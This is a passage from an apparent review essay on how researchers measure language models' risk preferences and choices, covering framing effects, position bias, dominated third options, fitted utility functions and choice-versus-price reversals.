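In the loss-worded outbreak and storm scenarios, leaving aside the theory's adjustments to probabilities, the certain loss of 400 is worse than the gamble when

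λ · 400^α > (2/3) · λ · 600^α.

The λ on each side cancels, and the remaining inequality is true whenever α is between 0 and 1. The preference for gambling therefore comes from the curvature of the value function and does not depend on loss aversion.

This affects how we should read studies that estimate loss aversion in models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) finds values of λ close to 1, compared with about 2 in people, so the models treated gains and losses almost equally. These estimates come from gambles that could either win or lose money, since λ has no separate effect on choices between losses alone. A model with a λ of 1 could still show the framing effect in the outbreak problem.

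If one value function produces the framing effects, its curvature should stay the same when other features of the wording change. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) tested this by replacing numerical probabilities with verbal expressions of the same probabilities. Prospect theory fitted some models and not others. Even where it fitted, the verbal expressions could change both the choices and the fitted parameters. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), a study of five models, found that the kind of gain or loss mattered too. A researcher could give each wording and topic its own parameters, but each addition would make the account explain less.

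Training also appears to matter. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found that conversational models were highly sensitive to whether outcomes were gains or losses, while reasoning models were not. In several pairs of related open models, the version trained for mathematical reasoning behaved more like an expected-payoff maximiser. A model counts as consistent in this study if it reverses its choice when winnings become debts, as a payoff maximiser would. This tests the effect of changing the outcomes more than the effect of changing their description, so a model that passes could still be sensitive to wording.

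### Chances of success and chances of failure

Zhang and colleagues tested how framing affects the advice a model gives someone else. In one prompt, the user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that it won't. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, and education and careers, each with four probabilities of success. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

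The recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 groups (32.41 percent), and 98.1 percent of these changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change, in 1,301 groups, was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Another 681 groups went from "yes" to "uncertain", and only 42 switched between "yes" and "no".

The researchers had three of the models answer conversational versions of the prompts several times to measure how much their answers ordinarily vary. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.12 percent of comparisons, while answers to gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.32 percent.

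Direct reversals are rare, which fits a single scale where low scores give "no", middling scores "uncertain" and high scores "yes". A small push from the wording would often move a score across one boundary but rarely across both. Two selves with opposite opinions would produce more direct reversals when control switched between them. Two selves with slightly different thresholds would not produce more of them, but would be hard to distinguish from one self whose scores shift.

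A bigger problem for the idea of a bold self is that loss wording had opposite effects in two studies. It made models gamble in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, but made them less willing to recommend a risky action in Zhang and colleagues' prompts. GPT-4o-mini was in both studies. Loss wording cut its safe choices from 83 to 23 percent in the first (without cards) and raised its average rating of an action's risk by 0.73 on a five-point scale in the second. If loss wording brings forward a self, that self would have to be bold when choosing and cautious when advising.

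An option may become less attractive when its description mentions only the bad outcome. This simpler distortion could explain both results, although neither study tested it. In the loss-worded outbreak problem, the safe option mentions only deaths, while the gamble includes a chance that nobody dies. The loss-worded advice prompts mention only the chance of failure. The effect on risk ratings also fits this explanation. Loss wording raised the ratings by 0.54 on average when the stated chance of failure was 80 percent, and by 0.11 when it was 20 percent.

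Zhang and colleagues then tried stating both probabilities, which reduced changes in the recommendation from 34.20 to 6.68 percent. This result doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because once both probabilities appear in a standard sentence, the gain and loss versions become the same prompt and only variation between repeated answers is left. Another intervention kept the original wording but told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the phrasing, which reduced changes only to 22.83 percent. Since the models had every number they needed, missing information about the probabilities can't explain the remaining changes.

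Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues class as a reasoning model, was among the models that changed their advice. It gave different recommendations under the two wordings in 32.56 percent of groups.

### Famous problems and edited versions

A model may also reproduce a human bias because it has read about the experiment. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) looked for this by comparing a model's answers to well-known psychology problems with its answers to edited versions. They studied Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text.

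Gain and loss wording barely changed Jev's choices. In the original problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 responses under gain wording and in 485 of 500 under loss wording. It made all 15 risky choices when the risky option was listed first. In the edited problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 1,000 responses.

The probabilities changed much more than the choices did. In the original problem, loss wording raised the average probability of the risky option by 34.31 percentage points. The reported confidence scores suggest that it rose from roughly 5 percent to 40 percent. Jev always returns the option with the higher probability, so its choice stayed the same as long as the risky option remained below 50 percent. A study that recorded only the choices would have found almost no framing effect.

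In the edited problem, loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by 10.67 points. Prospect theory with a fixed curvature predicts a shift towards the gamble in both versions, because the certain and risky options have the same expected value in each. The account in which a bold self gains weight under loss wording predicts the same shift. The result counts against both accounts, but it rests on one edited scenario, and the researchers collected its data in a separate run.

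Recall explains the original result better, because the human pattern appeared only in the famous version. Another test by Imperatrice and colleagues also suggests that familiarity matters. They asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The second can never be more probable than the first. Jev answered the famous version correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. It was wrong in 54 percent of responses to 30 further scenarios, though it always answered some of them correctly. The researchers caution that these results do not prove Jev memorised the original.

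If recall explains both results, Jev must have learned the correct answer to the probability question but the human mistake in the framing problem, since its probabilities moved toward that mistake. Unless an explanation based on recall predicts in advance which of the two a model will reproduce, it is compatible with either result.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests a narrower version of the recall hypothesis on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. When the prompt did not name the framing effect, the model nearly always chose the sure option under both wordings. When the prompt did name it, the model chose the sure option less often under loss wording, by 62 percentage points in the classic scenario and 79 points in invented scenarios unrelated to medicine. If the model were repeating the textbook statistic, the effect should have been largest in the classic scenario.

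Invented scenarios are not enough to rule out prior knowledge, because the model may have already learned the general pattern and applied it to new material. It may also have inferred that it was being tested and given the expected result. The study could not distinguish between these explanations. Other experiments share this problem. Chandramouli and Gernand's prompts did not name the framing effect, but they told each model that it was a participant in a decision-making study.

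### Disguising a game

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), made larger changes to the setting. It began with a version of the dictator game in which Player A offers Player B a share of a sum of money. A keeps the rest if B accepts and everything if B refuses, so a self-interested A should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half, but Google's Gemma 3 always offered zero.

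Cook and colleagues described these offers with a single utility function:

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share that A keeps. The α term penalizes keeping more than half, and the β term penalizes giving away more than half. (This α is unrelated to the one in prospect theory.) Offering nothing is worth 1 − α and offering half is worth 0.5, so A prefers an equal split when α is above 0.5. The researchers' estimates correspond to an α of about 2.3 for Mistral Small 3.2, which usually shared, and 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick, which usually did not.

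They then disguised the game as other financial decisions with the same payoffs. A currency trader could offer an institutional buyer a discount, a traveller could sell yen cheaply to a friend or acquaintance, or a landlord could reduce a tenant's rent. Most models became more self-interested. The two Llama 4 models' discounts fell to zero in the currency versions, and OLMo 2, which had offered about half in the plain game, cut the rent by roughly 6 to 22 percent. But Phi 4 still offered a discount of about half in one version of the yen problem, and Gemma 3 went from offering nothing to cutting the rent by about 12 percent.

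The change in behaviour may come from a fair self that acts in a game between two people and a self-interested self that acts in a market. A single utility function that takes account of the recipient could also explain both choices, because the disguises change who receives the money. Someone who shares a prize with another player has no obvious reason to give money to an institution that is willing to trade at the market price. If the recipient matters in this way, the options are different in the two settings, and the change in behaviour is not strictly a framing effect.

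The comparison between first and third person has a similar problem, because the recipient changed too. In the first-person prompt, the user was the other player and asked how much the model would "offer to me". In the third-person prompt, the model was Player A and the recipient was Player B. From the first prompt to the second, Mistral Small 3.1's offer rose from about 16 percent to 44 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick's fell from about 20 percent to 2 percent. When asked to advise Player A, several models recommended offering almost nothing. But that prompt also described Player A as wanting as many points as possible, so the drop can't be attributed to perspective alone.

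When answers to all three prompts are pooled, several models' offers form two clusters, one near zero and one near half. A selfish self and a fair self taking turns could produce this pattern. For Mistral Small 3.1, however, differences between the prompts explain about 89 percent of the variation in offers, so random switching between selves within a single prompt could explain little of it. The prompt could still determine which self answers.

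If the selves are personas, assigning a persona should affect the offers. Cook and colleagues gave the models 60 fictional profiles of Americans, with details such as age, occupation and education. The profiles explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but less than 6 percent in each of the other models tested. The other models tended to keep their preference for equal splits and justify it in terms that suited the character. The profiles were ordinary, so the test does not show how the models would respond to a deliberately selfish or generous character.

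The models' explanations also contain signs of recall. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40 percent was that people commonly accept offers of around 40 to 50 percent. That would be relevant in the better-known ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if the responder refuses. In the game Phi 4 was given, however, Player A does best when B refuses. Cook and colleagues think the disguises worked partly by directing models away from their knowledge of such games, but the researchers did not try to separate the effects of knowledge from those of preference.

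They also found an adjustment to the models' internal activity that worked in more than one setting. They computed it from pairs of currency-trading prompts that asked for either a rational or a fair agent, then applied it to the plain dictator game. Applying it in one direction moved offers towards zero, and applying it in the other moved them towards half. Something common to the two settings therefore affects the offers. It could be the balance between two selves or the value of α in one utility function. Telling these apart would require testing choices about something other than dividing money.

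### Looking for the same two selves

None of these studies tests whether the same two selves can explain the shifts across several scenarios, but some published results limit what such selves could be like.

With cards, GPT-4o-mini gambled in 79 percent of loss-worded runs about the reserve fund, 56 percent about the outbreak, 48 percent about the wildfire and 41 percent about the storm. It almost never gambled under gain wording. If loss wording gives a bold self the same weight in every scenario, and the other self never gambles, the bold self must decide at least 79 percent of the answers to produce the reserve fund result. It must then choose the safe option about half the time in the storm scenario to produce only 41 percent there. Such a self is possible, but "bold" no longer describes it well, and its preferences about each topic need independent evidence.

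Jev's results also rule out a pair of selves in which one is always more cautious, if loss wording shifts weight towards the same self in both problems. That self must be more inclined to gamble than the other in the original problem and less inclined in the edited one. The moving-weights test allows this because it requires only that each self keep its own choice rates.

The test needs three distinct wordings shared across many questions, and none of the studies used them. Chandramouli and Gernand used only gain and loss wording. Their paraphrases were specific to each scenario, and the cards could change what each self preferred. Zhang and colleagues used a third wording, which they called neutral, for all 240 scenarios. But it gave the probability of a positive outcome, as the gain wording did, so the two may be too similar to show much about how the weights change. None of the studies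 asked an unrelated question under gain and loss wording to see whether a self's other preferences changed with its attitude to risk.

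## Experiments that change the order and number of options

Rewording the description of an outbreak or a pay-off can change what a model infers about the options. Swapping the order of two options gives the model much less to infer from, so order effects are easier to interpret than wording effects.

Researchers knew about order effects before they began estimating models' preferences. In 2024, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported that reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions produced performance gaps of about 13 percent to well over 70 percent. They attributed the bias to cases where a model was uncertain between its top answers, as *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) recounts. Zheng and colleagues, also in 2024, traced much of the problem to the answer labels. According to *GYROval* (2026), a preference for particular label tokens,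 such as "A", matters more than a preference for particular positions. Both studies used questions with right answers, so they did not show whether order also affects choices between things a model might value.

The size of the bias varies widely between tasks. In *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first of two persuaders 45 to 58 percent of the time, close to even. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed 27 runs in which models chose between two texts, and found that order decided between 8 and 84 percent of the items, with a median of 40 percent. In two runs of the same comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 picked the first of two film summaries 11 percent of the time and then 49 percent. It would be hard to attribute such an unsteady bias to a stable self. People also have a position bias, and in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*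 (2026) theirs was stronger than that of most of the models.

### Six tests of consistency

The portfolio study by Buchanan and Foster has the most detailed evidence on choices without a right answer. They built 170 portfolios with expected returns from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations (how widely returns vary) from 10 to 55 percent. Twelve models chose between portfolios by producing a single token.

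Each two-option menu appeared twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Half the difference between label A's leads over label B in the two versions gave the preference between the options, and half the sum gave the bonus for label A. This bonus can differ from one menu to another without affecting the correction.

Buchanan and Foster used six tests:

- **Completeness:** the model should put all its probability on the listed labels.
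- **Reflexivity:** when both labels stand for the same portfolio, they should be equally probable.
- **Monotonicity:** a portfolio that dominates another, with a higher return and a lower risk, should be the more probable choice.
- **Transitivity:** a model that usually picks the first portfolio over the second and the second over the third should usually pick the first over the third.
- **Continuity:** as a portfolio changes step by step from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the model should pass through indifference.
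- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** adding a third portfolio that both of the others dominate should not change the odds between those two.

All twelve models passed the continuity test and passed the dominance test on every menu. Transitivity was at least 0.957 in every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku. Completeness was at least 0.90 in every model except Llama 3.1 70B. Most models scored much lower on reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last column of the table gives each model's estimated risk aversion, β.

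| Model | Identical options | Transitivity | Dominated third option | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
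| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

The score for identical options is 1 when the two labels are equally probable and 0 when one label has all the probability. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.836 corresponds to an average split of about 58 to 42. Qwen3 14B assigned more than 99.9 percent of the probability to one label. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the researchers had to estimate the split from 20 answers per menu, so even an unbiased model would score only about 0.82, which is still far above these models' scores.

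### A utility function for portfolios

Buchanan and Foster then fitted each model's choices with a quadratic utility function:

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ².

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent. A model with a β of zero would choose by expected return alone, and a higher β means a larger penalty for risk. A second parameter, κ, is the number of logits per point of utility.

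A portfolio with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30 has an R of 1,000, and a safer one with a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 15 has an R of 261. With Ministral 3's β of 0.0114, the riskier portfolio is worth 10 − 11.4 = −1.4 and the safer one 6 − 3.0 = 3.0, so the model should choose the safer one. With Gemma 4's β of 0.0045, the riskier portfolio is worth 5.5 and the safer one 4.8, so the model should choose the riskier one. The two portfolios are equally good when β is 4/739, or about 0.0054.

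All twelve models were averse to risk, with estimates of β from 0.0031 to 0.0114. In the open models, the utility function explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in position-corrected preferences. This is a good fit for a single utility function, but it holds for one wording of the question.

The researchers repeated the tests on the seven open models with two other prompts. One presented the figures compactly, and the other replaced a few words with neutral synonyms. Ministral 3's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with both prompts. In the example above, the safer portfolio's share would drop from about 61 percent to 48 percent with the compact prompt, reversing the model's preference. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the compact prompt and to 0.0058 with the synonyms. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

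These framing effects were largest in the two models with the lowest κ, whose preferences were weakest to begin with. In Llama 3.1 8B, ten points of utility are worth only about 0.4 logits under the original wording, compared with about 15 in Gemma 4. Because β is a ratio of two slopes, small changes in the logits can change it a lot when both slopes are close to zero. Someone who favours composite agency could still attribute the risk attitude under each wording to a separate self, but none of the prompts tested whether a preference unrelated to risk changed along with β.

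### Identical options and near-ties

When both labels stand for the same portfolio, neither a cautious self nor a bold self has any reason to prefer one label to the other, so a switch of control between them can't explain why Qwen3 14B put nearly all its probability on one label. The bias has to come from a habit of responding to labels or positions, which could originate in training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and warned that training could pass such a bias on to the model.

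The habit also affects choices between different portfolios, which contradicts Buchanan and Foster's claim in their main text that it appears only when the portfolios are identical. In their appendix, they counted how often an open model picked the same label before and after the swap, meaning that order and not content decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio dominated the other. It happened in 14 percent of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 percent where the fitted utility function assigned the two portfolios equal utility.

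One utility function plus a small push towards a label predicts this pattern, because the push determines the choice only when it is larger than the difference in value. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average push was 0.59 logits and each point of utility was worth 0.16 logits, so order should determine the choice between portfolios whose utilities differ by less than about 3.6 points.

Two selves could produce the same three percentages if the portfolio listed first determined which self took control. Both selves would choose the dominant portfolio in either order and disagree only about trade-offs between return and risk. The results for identical portfolios count against this account, which predicts that order has no effect on them. In six of the seven open models, the average push was larger between identical portfolios than between different ones. In Qwen3 14B, it was more than 7 logits between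 identical portfolios and about 1.4 between different ones.

That gap also means that the push is not a fixed bonus. Even when the choice was between different portfolios, its size and sometimes its direction depended on the menus. Qwen3 8B favoured the first option by 0.3 logits on average in the main set of menus, and the second by about 1 logit in randomly drawn menus. Estimating one bonus for the whole experiment and subtracting it will correct some menus by the wrong amount, but mirroring every menu avoids this problem.

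### The price of a hotel room's view

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, found similar instability when they estimated what models would pay for features of a hotel room. They gave three models 240 pairs of rooms costing between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The rooms differed in features such as the view, the floor and access to a club. They estimated how much each feature and the price affected the choice, then divided the feature's effect by the price's effect to get the amount of money that would offset the feature.

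Swapping the rooms in each pair changed these amounts. Llama 3.3 70B's estimate for a harbour view instead of a city view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from HK$264 to HK$241. Part of the change may be estimation error, since the view had no statistically significant effect on GPT-4o's choices before the swap.

The fitted equations also include a constant that measures the advantage of option B over option A. If the constant reflected something about the rooms, its sign should have reversed after the swap. It didn't reverse in any of the models, and in Llama 3.3 70B it barely changed, from −1.98 to −1.93. That model's preference for the label A was equivalent to roughly HK$960 in the first order and HK$660 in the second. The analysis excludes four smaller models, partly because they tended to pick the first room whatever it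 offered.

Paraphrasing the prompts also changed the estimates, most in Llama 3.3 70B, where some became negative, and least in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates were more stable in models whose choices were better explained by the fitted utilities. The average fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B. As in the portfolio study, the estimates changed most where the options' features influenced the choice least.

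Longer descriptions had a larger effect. Adding a few lines about the harbour view roughly doubled its value for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled it for the other two. But the new lines mentioned famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets, which made the view itself more attractive, so the effect was not purely one of framing. Cutting the description of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access, but this also removed benefits that a guest might pay for.

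Balancing the order can also hide a bias. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, point out that an AI shopper that favors whichever product comes first can appear indifferent if each product comes first half the time. An experimenter who sees a 50 percent choice rate needs to check each order separately before concluding that the model has no preference or that two opposed selves are taking turns.

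### A third option that no one should choose

Adding a dominated portfolio tests some composite accounts as well as the simpler ones. If a fixed mixture of selves makes the choices and every self respects dominance, no self ranks the added portfolio first. Each self therefore picks the same portfolio as before, and the shares of the original two do not change. A single utility function whose scores pass through softmax also predicts unchanged odds between the original two. These odds changed in all twelve models, which contradicts both predictions.

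The published scores don't show which models' valuations changed most. The score is 2/(1 + e^|D|), where D is the change in the log odds between the original two portfolios. Gemma 4's 0.122 corresponds to a change of about 2.7 logits, and Llama 3.1 8B's 0.920 to about 0.16. But a logit corresponds to far more utility in Llama 3.1 8B, and dividing by κ gives a shift of about 1.8 points of utility in Gemma 4 and 4.1 in Llama 3.1 8B. The valuation may therefore have changed more in Llama 3.1 8B, even though it has the best score. This comparison assumes that each model's average score is typical of its menus. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, sampling error lowers the scores further, because it makes the odds appear to change even when they haven't.

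Across all twelve models, the correlation between the scores for position bias and menu effects is only about 0.24. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the two are closely related, because Gemma 4 and Qwen3 14B scored badly on both tests. Gemma 2, however, chose almost evenly between identical options but had one of the lowest scores when a third option was added, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite showed the opposite pattern.

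The best argument for several selves is that the third option changes which self takes control, as frog's legs on a menu changed the restaurant customer's choice. A bad, risky portfolio might give more weight to a cautious self. If so, the odds between the original two portfolios should shift towards the safer one, and shift more on menus where the selves disagree more. This can be tested, but the published score measures only the size of the shift, not its direction.

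*Measuring the Machine* (2026) illustrates a similar effect with a question about values. When asked how important family is, a model might give 84 percent to "very important" if "not at all important" is among the answers, but 75 percent if it isn't. Adding an unpopular answer raises the share of another answer, which cannot happen with a fixed mixture of selves. A composite account could explain this only if the weights of the selves depended on whether the options include an answer the model hardly ever gives.

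Similar effects appear in tasks that don't involve values. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked Jev, the decision model that returns a probability for each option, to sort bank customers' questions and news stories into categories. For each text, they took the correct category and its strongest rival, then added a third. In the bank and customer-service questions, adding an unrelated category that received at most 0.1 percent of the probability still shifted the log odds between the other two by 0.20 to 0.23. Run-to-run noise shifted them by 0.15 to 0.17.

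Adding a category similar to the rival took probability mainly from the rival. When the researchers added a paraphrase of the rival, the correct category's share fell only from 65.6 to 64.0 percent. If each option had a fixed score, the share would have fallen to about 49 percent. Jev's score for each option evidently depended on the meaning of the others, so there is no need to suppose that a different self had taken over sorting the bank questions.

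The effect seems to depend on scoring the options together, as the portfolio models did. Among other systems in the study, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which had all the options in its prompt, showed shifts of 0.70 to 1.10, while Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, showed shifts of only 0.01 to 0.03. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option also kept the shifts to 0.02 or less, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

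### Installing a known risk attitude

Fine-tuning allows a more direct check, because the experimenter knows which utility function the model was trained to follow. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β, one almost risk-neutral (0.0001) and one more risk-averse (0.0045). On menus not used in training, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

They report that fine-tuning can also improve the consistency scores, but installing a utility function was not enough to do this reliably. The final training also penalised the model directly for favouring a label and for changing the odds when a dominated option appeared. An earlier version without these penalties hit its targets for β just as closely but did worse with a third option. Its score for identical options rose with one β target and fell with the other.

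| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Identical options | Transitivity | Dominated third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| β = 0.0001, earlier training | 0.606 | 1.000 | 0.355 |
| β = 0.0001, added penalties | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| β = 0.0045, earlier training | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.587 |
| β = 0.0045, added penalties | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.800 |

The earlier versions followed one utility function almost exactly when choosing between two portfolios, and it explained more than 99 percent of the variation. Adding a dominated third option still changed the odds, by about 1.5 logits in the near-neutral version. Part of the fall from the original score reflects a much higher κ after training. In points of utility, the shift fell from about 4 to about 2 after training but did not disappear. A model can therefore fail this test while following a single utility function on pairs,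 so failure is poor evidence for a second utility function.

The near-neutral version also shows that the position habit is separate from the risk attitude. Adding the penalties barely changed its β but raised its score for identical options from 0.606 to 0.994. The penalties removed the habit and left the utility function in place, as one would expect if the habit were a separate bias in how the model responds. All of these tests used portfolios, so they don't show whether the installed attitude would also govern choices about health or careers, as it would have to if it belonged to a self.

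### Answers after reasoning

A single-token answer shows the choice a model makes before it writes out any reasoning, and Buchanan and Foster selected models that normally answer this way. In a smaller test, they told four open models to explain their reasoning before answering. The push towards the first option grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen3 8B it reversed, from 0.30 towards the first option to 1.14 towards the second. Reasoning generally raised κ as well, but not enough to offset the larger push. In Llama 3.1 8B, the push rose from the equivalent of about 4.5 points of utility to about 14.

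Other research suggests that reasoning makes models more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used additional reasoning tokens complied better with the axioms of expected utility. The two results are compatible, because those axioms concern whether preferences between options are consistent with one another, and a model can comply with them better while still favouring a particular label. Telling an ordinary model to explain its answer is also different from training a model to reason.

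Models trained to reason also show order effects. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products, and listing a product first lowered its chance of selection by 16 to 37 percentage points. The effect was 31 points for GPT-5, 32 for o3 and 37 for DeepSeek R1. The smallest effect, for Claude Sonnet 4, was not statistically significant. Ratings affected choices much more than position did in all six models, with higher ratings raising the chance of selection by 74 to 98 points.

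## Experiments that compare different ways of asking

When researchers swap two portfolios or add a third, the model still has to pick one. They can also ask about the same preference through a different task, such as naming a price. Answers often disagree between tasks, in people as well as in models. Research on people has found ways that a single set of preferences can produce this disagreement, though an advocate of composite agency could say that a different self responds to each task.

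### Choices and prices in people

Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often chose a bet they were likely to win, then put a higher price on a long shot. Many later researchers concluded from such reversals that people have no stored preference between the bets and construct one when asked, using a method that depends on the task. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, return to a simpler idea, that each person has one stable preference and that choices and prices both measure it with error. Lichtenstein and Slovic had rejected a version of this idea in which all students misreport at the same rate within a task. In the newer model, people can make more mistakes when they are close to indifference.

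In this model, each person values a gamble at a fixed sum of money. A random error shifts that sum whenever the person chooses or names a price, and the errors may be larger in one task than in the other. Suppose someone values a 50 percent chance of $30 at $16 and is offered a choice between the gamble and a certain $14. If the errors in choosing have a standard deviation of $4, this person will take the $14 31 percent of the time. If the errors in pricing have a standard deviation of $2, they will price the gamble below $14 only 16 percent of the time. They look more cautious when choosing than when pricing, although the gamble is worth $16 to them in both tasks.

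If errors are as likely to be positive as negative, the model implies that one person's rates of choosing the safe option and of pricing it higher must fall on the same side of 50 percent. A group's average rates can fall on opposite sides. Suppose half of a group almost always choose the safe option but price it higher only half the time, while the other half choose it half the time and almost never price it higher. The group as a whole then chooses the safe option about 75 percent of the time and prices it higher about 25 percent of the time. That 50-point gap is the largest that stable preferences allow under the model's weakest assumptions.

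O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these limits to 323 experiments from the earlier literature and 424 from two recent papers. In roughly 70 to 80 percent of them, people looked more cautious when choosing. But even under the strictest assumptions, 80 to 90 percent were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

However, comparing group averages is a weak test. In the two recent papers, the same people also gave both choices and valuations. When the researchers linked these and assumed that preferences and errors are normally distributed, they rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 datasets. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the datasets and less cautious in the other half, so the results don't fit a pattern of cautious choosing and bold pricing. The rejections could also mean that preferences or errors aren't normally distributed.

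The limit on individuals is especially useful for studying language models, because an experimenter can ask one model the same question hundreds of times. If a model chose the safe bet in 80 percent of runs but priced it higher in only 20 percent, symmetric noise around one preference could not explain the difference.

### How one utility function can produce a reversal

A single utility function could still produce preference reversals if pricing errors tend to go in one direction. Shubatt and Yang, who used phone plans to show that some comparisons are harder than others, apply the same idea to prices. One of their gambles offers a 94 percent chance of $4.75, and the other offers a 19 percent chance of $23.50. Both pay about $4.47 on average, so a risk-averse person should prefer the first.

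In these experiments, people price a gamble by marking where on a list of sure amounts they would switch from the gamble to the money. For a simple gamble, the relevant amounts run from zero to the prize. When the gamble is hard to compare with sure money, the switching point moves towards the middle of that range. A 94 percent chance of $4.75 is almost the same as sure money, so its price is fairly accurate. A 19 percent chance of $23.50 is much harder to compare, so its price moves towards $11.75, the middle of its range, which is far more than the gamble is worth.

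The table gives an example for a mildly risk-averse person whose utility for an amount w is w^0.9. The strength of each pull towards the middle is invented, and the calculation simplifies the published model, in which people combine noisy impressions with prior expectations.

| | 94% chance of $4.75 | 19% chance of $23.50 |
|---|---|---|
| True value in sure money | $4.43 | $3.71 |
| Middle of the range | $2.38 | $11.75 |
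| Pull towards the middle | 5% | 20% |
| **Stated price** | **$4.33** | **$5.32** |
| True value as a chance of $24 | 21.9% | 18.6% |
| Middle of the range | 47% | 9.5% |
| Pull towards the middle | 20% | 5% |
| **Stated chance** | **26.9%** | **18.2%** |

This person prefers the likely win but prices the long shot a dollar higher. In the lower half of the table, the person gives a chance instead of a price, stating what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble. The long shot is now easy to compare, because it is itself a small chance of winning about $24. The likely win gets the inflated value, and the reversal disappears.

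Shubatt and Yang tested this on 151 people, using three gambles that were likely to win, three long shots, and versions of each with larger prizes. In direct choices, most people picked the likely wins. Those who valued the gambles in money put higher average prices on the long shots, while those who gave their valuations as probabilities favoured the likely wins. People also reported being 56 percent more uncertain about long shots than about likely wins when answering in money, but 16 percent less uncertain when answering in probabilities. A similar experiment with delayed payments, such as $27 in 750 days against $8.25 in 30 days, also found a reversal that disappeared when people answered in days instead of money.

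Something other than hard comparisons could also explain the flip. If people setting a price start from the amount to win, as Lichtenstein and Slovic thought, people asked to answer with a probability may start from the chance of winning and so overvalue the gamble that is more likely to win. Under either explanation, people could still have only one ranking of the gambles.

### The lottery test on language models

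No published study seems to have run this test on a language model, asking it both to choose between two lotteries and to price each one separately. Some studies cover half of it. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) had GPT-4o accept or reject a series of sure amounts in place of each gamble and repeated the procedure 15 times. GPT-4o often misjudged the size of the sure amount when a gamble had a negative average payoff, so a strange price may reflect a misunderstanding rather than a preference. Reusens and colleagues inferred their hotel-room prices from choices and never asked a model to name a price. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from fifteen choice tasks with preferences inferred from play in strategic games, but the tasks are all choices from menus.

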